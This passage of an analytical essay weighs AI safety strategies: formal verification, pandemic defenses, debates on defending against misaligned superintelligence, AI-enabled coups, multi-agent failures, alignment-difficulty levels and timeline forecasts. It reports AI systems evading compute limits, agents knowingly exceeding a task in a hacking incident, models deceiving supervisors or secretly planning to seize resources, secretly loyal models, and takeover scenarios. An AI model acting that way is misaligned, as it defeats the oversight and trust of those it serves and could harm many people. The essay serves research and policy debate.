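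The figures make the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because fixes come later than reports, Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws, and some reports need no fix. But a published fix protects only the people who install it.

Early access to a strong model helps defenders much less than it first seems. If attackers get a comparable model six months later, they will find many of the same flaws still open. More money for maintainers, or AI that writes patches good enough to accept with little review, might now do more for security than AI that is better at finding flaws.

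### Proving software safe

Defenders could also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a given range, instead of relying on finding flaws one at a time. Experts used to need years to do this for a substantial program. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and a company called Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

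The team began with existing fuzz tests and turned the expected result of each into a precise statement, such as "the program never crashes." Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks and cover every input under 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing can't cover that many inputs, because trying every possible input of just ten bytes, at a million per second, would take about 38 billion years.

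But the proofs cover only 239 particular ways of running the libraries, as programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. They also rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, and a program can be free of all three and still let an intruder in. For example, one flaw on Anthropic's dashboard let outsiders bypass the login of the chat software Rocket.Chat and gain an administrator's powers.

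Ruling out such flaws requires someone to state exactly what the software should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that this has become the hard part now that AI can write the proofs. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if customers agree, but the point is sound, because a correct proof doesn't protect anyone if it proves the wrong statement. Companies may also decline to switch to verified code, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out, and old languages such as COBOL may lack verification tools.

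Even so, these proofs are probably the best evidence so far that AI can help defenders more than attackers. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws in a piece of code, rather than fixing one as a patch does, so even an attacker with a better model can't find flaws of that class there. If the method extends to complete systems, defenders could eventually no longer need to find flaws before attackers do.

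### Slowing a pandemic

Some biological defenses work against diseases that nobody has identified yet, though no biological defense can rely on proofs. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in indoor air, whatever the virus is. Sequencing the genetic material in air or wastewater can reveal an unfamiliar virus that ordinary PCR tests can't detect because they look for known sequences.

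Buterin estimated the combined effect in a July 2025 essay, reproduced in Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people immediately so that they can isolate threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would bring the number down to one or less, and the outbreak would die out.

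These are rough guesses, and they depend heavily on how many places have the equipment. If half of all infections happen in places without cleaner air, the fourfold reduction shrinks to 1.6-fold and the total reduction to about sevenfold. That would still stop a virus like the original strain of Covid-19, which spread to about three people per case. Measles would keep spreading, because a patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would still infect about two.

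William Wells and colleagues found that far fewer pupils caught measles in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps during a 1940s epidemic near Philadelphia. Later trials elsewhere were disappointing, probably because children also infected each other outside the classroom, for example on school buses. So the lamps can work, but protecting a few buildings may achieve little.

For now, most places have no such protection. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. Fitting out millions of buildings takes years, so people would have to start before anyone knows whether AI will make engineered pandemics likely. The protection would also reduce ordinary illness, which makes starting early much easier to justify.

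### Can any defense hold against superintelligence?

Everything so far concerns people who attack with AI. A misaligned superintelligence would be a much harder opponent, but Buterin argued in the July 2025 essay that defense might not be hopeless even then.

The essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI system gains the trust of the American government and takes over much of the economy. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, triggers them all at once, and hunts down the survivors with drones.

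Buterin doubts that AI will advance this fast, but accepts the timeline for the sake of argument. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely change, even though it also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

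The essay makes a similar argument about software. Attackers have an advantage while only they have an excellent tool for finding flaws, but once everyone has one, programmers can run it before releasing their code. And if millions of copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes. To counter manipulation, Buterin wants people to have a personal AI that works for them and is nearly as capable as the manipulator.

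Buterin doesn't expect people to win a conflict with AI cleanly, but he thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI system from trying. Suppose the system values complete control at 100, a failed attack at 0 and its present influence at 80. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%. If its present influence is worth only 20, any chance above 20% is enough. Defenses are therefore much better at deterring a system that already has a lot to lose than one that expects its developers to shut it down soon.

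Buterin acknowledges that this case holds only if local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to prepare.

In reply, Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, that longer timelines would leave more room for defense, and that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. But Kokotajlo asked who would build the defenses. In the scenario, the leading companies have already absorbed or beaten their rivals, and the only superintelligent systems are misaligned. Such a system could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that might stop it. A country such as France could also make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots.

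In the discussion, Tom Davidson thought a defender six months behind could cope, because both a takeover and large-scale construction would take years. He also suggested asking human experts separately for the best defensive ideas and treating any that the AI had left out as a warning sign. Abram Demski worried that rival systems would share the same faults, since companies train them with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden thought several misaligned systems would probably cooperate against people, though Davidson replied that one of them might prefer to make a deal with people and expose the rest.

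Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that defenses rarely arrive in time even when they are possible. He pointed out that chatbots had already drawn some users into delusions, and nobody had first built an AI to talk them out of it. The example counts against any plan that relies on defenses appearing by themselves, but much less against a plan to fund them in advance.

Buterin is right only if at least one trustworthy AI system stays close to the leader in ability, run by people the leader can't control, for long enough to build real protection. Having many developers helps only if they don't all fail in the same way. If each of five developers had an independent 20% chance of building a trustworthy superintelligence, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 67%. If they all relied on the same flawed method, the chance would be close to 20%.

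Kokotajlo is right only if a lead of some months is decisive, people keep trusting the leading system until it is too late, and every other system near the frontier is misaligned, absorbed or too weak to matter. These conditions are also demanding, but they are correlated, because a fast enough takeoff makes most of them likely.

Kokotajlo has the stronger argument on the point that matters most for deciding what to work on first. People can't build defenses against a superintelligence without help from AI that is nearly as capable, and they can't rely on that AI unless someone has aligned it. Defense against superintelligence therefore can't come first, although it may determine whether one developer's failure is fatal. This argument doesn't apply to criminals, terrorists and hostile states using widely available models, and the case for starting on defenses against them immediately is strong.

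Neither Kokotajlo nor Buterin wants to rely on defense alone. Kokotajlo favors international regulation of advanced AI development. Buterin would also slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and notes that the secure chips defenders need could also help inspectors verify compliance.

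## Are governance and misuse the real constraint, and not alignment?

Even if developers solve alignment, the people who direct AI systems may intend something terrible, or pursue reasonable goals in ways that together cause a disaster.

Some researchers think alignment is close enough to solved that governance and misuse are now the main worries. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable,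 but he expects it to get harder once models are superhuman.

If the optimists are right, the outcome depends on who controls AI and how institutions use it. Several arguments of varying strength support that conclusion.

### Coups with obedient machines

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them refusing can bring the dictator down. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which AI more capable than human experts could remove this check:

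- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors until some of them were running military equipment.
- A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack a country's military robots.

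The plotters might not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup while other forces stayed out of it.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys military robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots later carry out illegal orders that make a coup possible. The robots have not developed goals of their own, and better alignment techniques would not have settled whether the law or the head of state should come first.

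Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and give several independent parties access to the best systems. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. Some of this is technical work that alignment researchers already know how to do. The rest involves limiting the powers of presidents and chief executives, who may be able to remove those limits.

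These protections can also shift the danger by making it easier for a different group to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official. Power may also stay spread out without special effort, for example if no developer gets far ahead of the others. Most powerful people have a reason to keep power spread out, because they would lose out if a rival took over.

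### Help for a terrorist

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an AI system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola.

A developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects such refusals to be unstable, since armies, open-source groups and people who object to restrictions on knowledge will all want models without them. Refusals can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to be much more helpful for making pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

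Groups that want mass death are rare, but they exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and carried out several attacks with sarin and other chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders hoped. Nielsen worries that AI will give such groups the competence they have lacked.

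Refusals can also fail to prevent misuse when each request is acceptable on its own. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, imagines a small group of hackers who would normally give up on a target because its software is unfamiliar. An AI system explains the software, interprets logs and adapts code for them. Together, its answers make the attack feasible.

This is a good argument against relying on alignment alone. As an argument about what to do first, it leads back to the case for defense, and its strength depends on the offense-defense balance, which is still unsettled.

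### Aligned systems that fail together

Suppose there are 100 diners and 100 restaurant tables, and each diner's AI assistant books two tables so that its user can choose later. The first 50 diners take all the tables and use only half of them. The other 50 have nowhere to eat, even though every assistant has served its user faithfully.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that the main difficulty is shifting from building capable AI to living with many AI systems at once. Developers usually train a system as if the world responded to it in a fixed way, so that P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, doesn't depend on the system's overall policy, π. Once many people use the system, others adapt to it, and the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a), which does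 depend on the policy. Double booking, for example, looked like a good strategy in the old data but stops working when everyone does it.

Several stable patterns of behavior may then be possible, some much better than others. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean how a society selects the good ones. They want developers to test AI systems against people and machines that adapt, and to treat institutions as part of the design. In the restaurant example, a small deposit for each booking would help more than a better-aligned assistant.

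Großmann makes the more general claim that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group, and an aligned group may still do harm when it interacts with institutions. The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. In one experiment he describes, Shen and colleagues built teams of AI agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The teams achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal, but private communication sometimes led them to pursue conflicting goals. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

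The same problem affects the best-known real case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but carried on, partly because its peers were doing it. The group clearly made things worse, but an agent that knowingly exceeds its task is misaligned on its own, so the incident is evidence for more alignment work as well as for studying groups. *Worse Together* (2026) adds that, unlike these agents, agents working for different users may not even share a goal.

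Gradual disempowerment is a more alarming version of the argument, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them as workers, advisers and decision-makers, without any system trying to seize power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises a strong objection. If alignment is solved, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies can ask truthful AI advisers where events are heading, and they have every reason to stop before they lose control themselves. The notes put the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That is one person's guess, but the reasoning is sound. Most people could still lose their influence in this way, so the worst result of bad interactions may look much like the result of a coup.

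### What companies will pay for

Companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to align it, because customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files. Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" and thinks the market undersupplies everything else. Staffing figures fit this view. About 1,000 people work on alignment and control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, but only a few dozen work on preventing AI-driven concentration of power. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on power concentration, worth $4 million.

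Research on risks from many interacting AI systems has a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that at most fifty people in the world study these risks full-time. Everyone would benefit from the research, so no single firm has enough reason to pay for it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found only six papers connecting the work of AI safety and AI ethics researchers on the subject.

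Companies have even less reason to fund limits on their own power. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues that competition and self-preservation push them to increase their bargaining power and make later political action harder, even if nobody there is malicious. Forethought recommends security that can stop a company's own chief executive from tampering with a model, but that chief executive may not want to pay for it.

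But the funding argument applies only to alignment work that makes products better. If a company would have paid for that work anyway, a donor who pays for it only saves the company money. A method for aligning superintelligence, however, may earn nothing for years, and research that could show a product is unsafe to sell may cost the company a great deal. The market can undersupply this kind of alignment work just as it undersupplies protection against coups. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. On that view, governance is the constraint because alignment depends on it.

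### What 59 specialists wanted in February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Its organizers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers included in the public results. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents rated whether each problem should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

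| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | Median 2033, mean 2034 |
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely (48 answers) | Median 2030, mean 2030 |
| Resources for AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Resources for making a surviving future better | +0.51 |
| Resources for misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |
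| Chose technical safety research as a top priority for growth | 15% |

Respondents' estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine gave 70% or more. Some pointed out that disempowerment need not mean extinction, or even a bad future. But respondents broadly agreed about AI-enabled human takeover, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it.

Respondents could name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, while advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States came near the top.

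The score for misaligned takeover was slightly negative overall, but views differed by timeline. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on this risk, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially toward spending less. The overall score therefore depends on how many people with long timelines attended.

One commenter objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Widely read memos at the event, some of them on the organizers' reading list, had also urged more attention to AI-enabled takeover. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter asked whether the strongest critics of the consensus, including people from MIRI and the movement to pause AI, had attended.

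The survey had only 59 selected respondents, so it is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. It is better evidence that people who worry a lot about AI think work other than alignment research is short of people and money, even though they might be expected to favor alignment research.

### Neglected is not the same as binding

The survey asked where *more* resources should go. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the biggest danger could still answer "less" if that problem already gets most of the attention, particularly if they assumed a fixed total budget. 80,000 Hours similarly ranks takeover by misaligned AI as the most pressing problem but calls the concentration of power badly neglected.

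A small calculation shows how the two ideas differ. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers solve alignment and, if they do, a 50% chance that nobody misuses the result. If a good outcome requires both, its chance is 15%. Suppose also that 1,000 people work on alignment and 40 on misuse of power, and that doubling either group would raise the chance of success on its problem by five percentage points.

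Ten new recruits would then add about 13 times as much to the overall chance by joining the smaller governance group. Alignment would still be the tighter bottleneck, because perfect alignment would raise the overall chance to 50%, while perfect governance would raise it only to 30%. If the chance of solving alignment were 90%, governance would be the tighter bottleneck as well as the better place for new recruits.

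### If alignment fails

People who put alignment first reply that all of these arguments assume alignment succeeds. A general can't rule through a robot army that has stopped obeying, and a society can't choose among good arrangements of aligned systems if it has no aligned systems. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. Phase 2 covers the problems of a world with aligned AI. In the starkest version of the alignment-first view, held by Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, it would make no difference who owned a superintelligence. Lawfare quotes them as saying that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

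The reply is weaker in the case of terrorism, because a terrorist only needs a model obedient enough to answer a question, and existing models already are. Forethought also denies that the risk of coups depends on alignment. A leader might use an AI system to take power without realizing that it is misaligned, and hold power until the system takes it.

But that sequence ends with the AI in charge, the outcome that proponents of alignment-first strategies most want to prevent. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* explains that this is likely because a plotter has to trust the AI with the means to seize a country and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. Preventing coups would therefore close off one path to an AI takeover, but a misaligned superintelligence might still find others.

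## How do beliefs about alignment difficulty and timelines change the order?

Which route should come first depends heavily on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) say which of three strategies they would choose for each combination of difficulty and timeline.

- In cooperative development, national and international rules help careful developers stay ahead, and those developers use their AI to build protective technology. Dangerous abilities still spread eventually, but by then society has defenses.
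- In strategic advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. It then uses its dominance to keep dangerous AI in check.
- In a global moratorium, states together halt or greatly slow the most advanced development, to gain time for alignment, governance and defense.

The moratorium is a coordination-first strategy. Cooperative development is largely defensive acceleration, so it is closest to defense-first, although it also needs some regulation and AI trustworthy enough to build the defenses. Strategic advantage is alignment-first in that it fails if alignment fails, because the one dominant system would then be misaligned. But people can put alignment first without wanting a national race. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, wrote their alignment plans for a world with several competing companies.

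### Ten levels of difficulty

The analysis measures difficulty on a scale from *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which built on an idea by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Each level is defined by the simplest method that would align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody sets reckless goals |
| 2 | Careful human feedback on the model's behavior |
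| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback from AI |
| 4 | AI help in supervising work that people can't check alone |
| 5 | The same, with AI also researching better supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the model's internal activity |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn why they misbehave |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalize |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
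| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

At levels 1 to 3, existing methods work if developers apply them carefully, and failures are usually visible. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing use because its goal was to complete research and did not include those limits. The system did not hide this, so its developers could notice and fix the problem.

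At levels 4 to 7, good behavior under observation is no longer good evidence of alignment. For example, an assistant might learn to be truthful only when someone can check its answers. If asked whether a new policy will raise the budget deficit, it gives the answer its supervisors would like to hear, because nobody will know the truth for years. Better supervision might fix that. A harder case is a factory-scheduling system that produces excellent schedules while secretly waiting for a safe moment to seize more computers. Catching it would probably require looking inside the model.

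At levels 8 to 10 of alignment difficulty, methods that work on weaker systems suddenly fail on stronger ones. Researchers might stop every kind of deception in systems up to human level, then apply the same methods to a more capable system that has found a way around them, and they may not get another try.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests that its scale is uneven, with big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Someone who thinks an aligned AI only needs to automate alignment research will place the problem lower on the scale than someone who thinks it must protect the whole world.

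The evidence from current models is mixed. The success of Kutasov and colleagues' advice data fits the easy levels, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehavior in unfamiliar situations suggests that developers already need some of the methods from levels 4 to 6. Neither result is much evidence about level 8, because researchers would also see early successes there before their methods failed.

### Which strategy suits which situation

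Martin and colleagues define timelines as the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. These are their preferences:

| Difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is about three years away or less | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
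| Levels 4–7 | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage around levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
| Levels 8–10 | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly under ten years | Cooperative development |

If advanced AI is more than 20 years away, there is time to develop regulation, defenses and new ideas about alignment. A national race would speed up AI and worsen international tensions without bringing dominance any sooner. Even if alignment is very hard, an immediate push for a moratorium might use up political support long before people need it.

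If alignment is easy but advanced AI is less than five years away, the main worry is misuse. Rivals have strong reasons to race, and dangerous abilities might spread before most of society has adopted defenses. Martin and colleagues think a single government-led project could limit that spread. If AI is only about three years away, they consider a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because no society could adapt that quickly.

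If alignment is moderately difficult, regulation becomes harder because an inspector may not be able to tell an aligned model from one that only behaves well during inspections. A central project could do as much alignment research as it wanted, but would be under pressure to skip some to stay ahead. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody can control what they build. Stopping AI development is then the only good option unless AI is decades away.

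For short and medium timelines, the case for putting alignment research first is strongest when alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is easy, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* recommends moving resources toward misuse, economic effects and geopolitics. If it is nearly impossible, even decades of intense research may not be enough, and the most valuable technical work may be tests that persuade people to stop building these systems by showing how dangerous they are.

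Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from automating little of the economy to automating all of it, also affects the choice of strategy. A slow takeoff favors cooperative development because laws and defenses have time to catch up, while a fast one favors strategic advantage because a single project can gain a decisive lead and make decisions quickly. A fast takeoff also strengthens the case for a moratorium but leaves less time to negotiate one, so Martin and colleagues think states should either agree early or prepare an agreement that takes effect automatically when AI reaches a dangerous ability.

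The offense-defense balance mostly reinforces the pattern in the table. Shorter timelines tend to favor attackers because defenses spread slowly. Harder alignment also favors attackers because defenders have fewer AI systems they can trust. If the attackers' advantage is temporary, one well-protected project might hold out until defenses improve. A lasting advantage strengthens the case for a moratorium.

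### When nobody knows how hard alignment is

The table shows the best choice for someone who knows the difficulty and the timeline and has no prior preference among the strategies, if every strategy is feasible. But Martin and colleagues think cooperative development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest. A reader who expects a national race to cause a war also has reason to rate strategic advantage lower in every cell.

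One way to handle the uncertainty is to choose a strategy that is easy to change. Governments can turn cooperative development into a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules, but an arms race is difficult to stop. A moratorium is somewhat easier to end, though if chips keep improving during the pause, AI progress could be very fast afterward. For these reasons, Martin and colleagues treat cooperative development as the default. But flexibility helps less on short timelines, because governments may not have time to change course.

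A commenter on the analysis objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favors a moratorium, because a catastrophe would be so much worse than a delay. A co-author agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium, but replied that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible. It would slow the most careful developers, who might otherwise have built defenses, and leave someone else to build a misaligned system.

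Some invented numbers show when each of them is right. Suppose that without a halt the risk of catastrophe is 10% if alignment is easy and 60% if it is hard. A lasting halt leaves a 20% risk either way, for example from war or from governments abusing their monitoring powers. If h is the probability that alignment is hard, carrying on has a risk of

0.1 + 0.5h.

A guaranteed halt is therefore safer once h is above 20%, which supports the commenter.

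But nobody can guarantee a halt. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt adds 10 percentage points to the risk of carrying on. The attempt then has a risk of

0.2q + (1 − q)(0.2 + 0.5h),

which is lower than the risk of carrying on only if h > 0.2/q. The next table gives the value of h above which the attempt is worthwhile, for different amounts of harm from failure.

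| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Failure adds no risk | Failure adds 5 points | Failure adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 20% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

A low chance of success is a reason not to attempt a halt only if failure would do harm or the effort could have gone to something better. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard should support an attempt with even a 10% chance of success if failure would be harmless, but should oppose one with a 50% chance if failure would be harmful. So people who agree about alignment can still disagree about a halt, depending on how much harm they expect a failed attempt to do. Negotiations that collapse before anyone has slowed down probably do little harm, but a pledge that only the careful companies keep could do a lot.

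How much harm a successful halt would do also matters. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little, and that people are unlikely to forget to restart such a useful technology. If Grace is right, the 20% risk assumed for a lasting halt is too high. Lowering it to 10% would make a guaranteed halt at least as safe as carrying on, however easy alignment was. But if an attempt had a 25% chance of success and failure added 10 points of risk, it would still be worthwhile only if h was above 60%.

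The difficulty scale hardly matters to people who are nearly certain that alignment is hard. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents this near-certainty as the position of MIRI's researchers. With h close to 1, even the harmful kind of attempt is worthwhile if it has a better than 20% chance of succeeding.

### How soon transformative AI might arrive

Several forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. It observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

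Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model from less than three months earlier.

They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly define this as an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from their full model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The latest comes from extending a trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work.

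The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large change came less than three months later. A strategy that takes years to carry out can't depend on the latest update.

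Other forecasters disagree about both the dates and which event to forecast. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (2026) and brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also gave estimates that month.

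| Forecaster | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
| Jurkovic | Median for superintelligence perhaps early 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
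| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of the same; median for full automation 2040 |

Most of these dates fall in the table's column for the shortest timelines, and so does a 2027 date, even for someone who thinks alignment is easy. Erdil's median and the February survey's median of 2033 for AGI both fall in the middle column.

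*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt the shortest forecasts. The METR report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but superintelligence may require data from other fields, which could take much longer to collect. Anthropic may also have been running more experiments. If its computing power for experiments grew at twice the usual rate, that alone could speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24.

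Tadepalli also thinks that staff overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median researcher would give up about 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only 1.3 times faster, though that figure excludes any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided.

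*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares forecasts with data on the tasks AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so this is a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from benchmark trends. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which concerns how fast Anthropic's AI is improving.

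A short timeline also doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster even without more computing power. If it doesn't, years might pass between the first automated researchers and superintelligence, and cooperative development could still succeed.

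Superintelligence in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, but the evidence isn't strong enough to treat it as the expected outcome. The strategy people choose also affects the date, because a national race would bring it forward and a moratorium would push it back. Most estimates in the table are for a world in which nobody slows down.

### Why short timelines support opposite conclusions

Short timelines make a halt more valuable and harder to arrange. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of hard alignment and 10 points of harm from a failed attempt, attempting a halt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above two in three. If having less time for alignment and defense adds 15 points to the risk unless the halt succeeds, that threshold falls to one in three. But negotiators who would have had a 70% chance of success over ten years might have only a 20% chance in one, which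 would be too low to justify the attempt.

People who expect negotiators to fail conclude that they shouldn't rely on coordination. Martin and colleagues describe Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that on short timelines the pressure to race is too strong to avoid, so the only option is to win. But winning works as a strategy only if the winner can align what it builds in the same short time. Christiano told Patel that no current alignment approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion.

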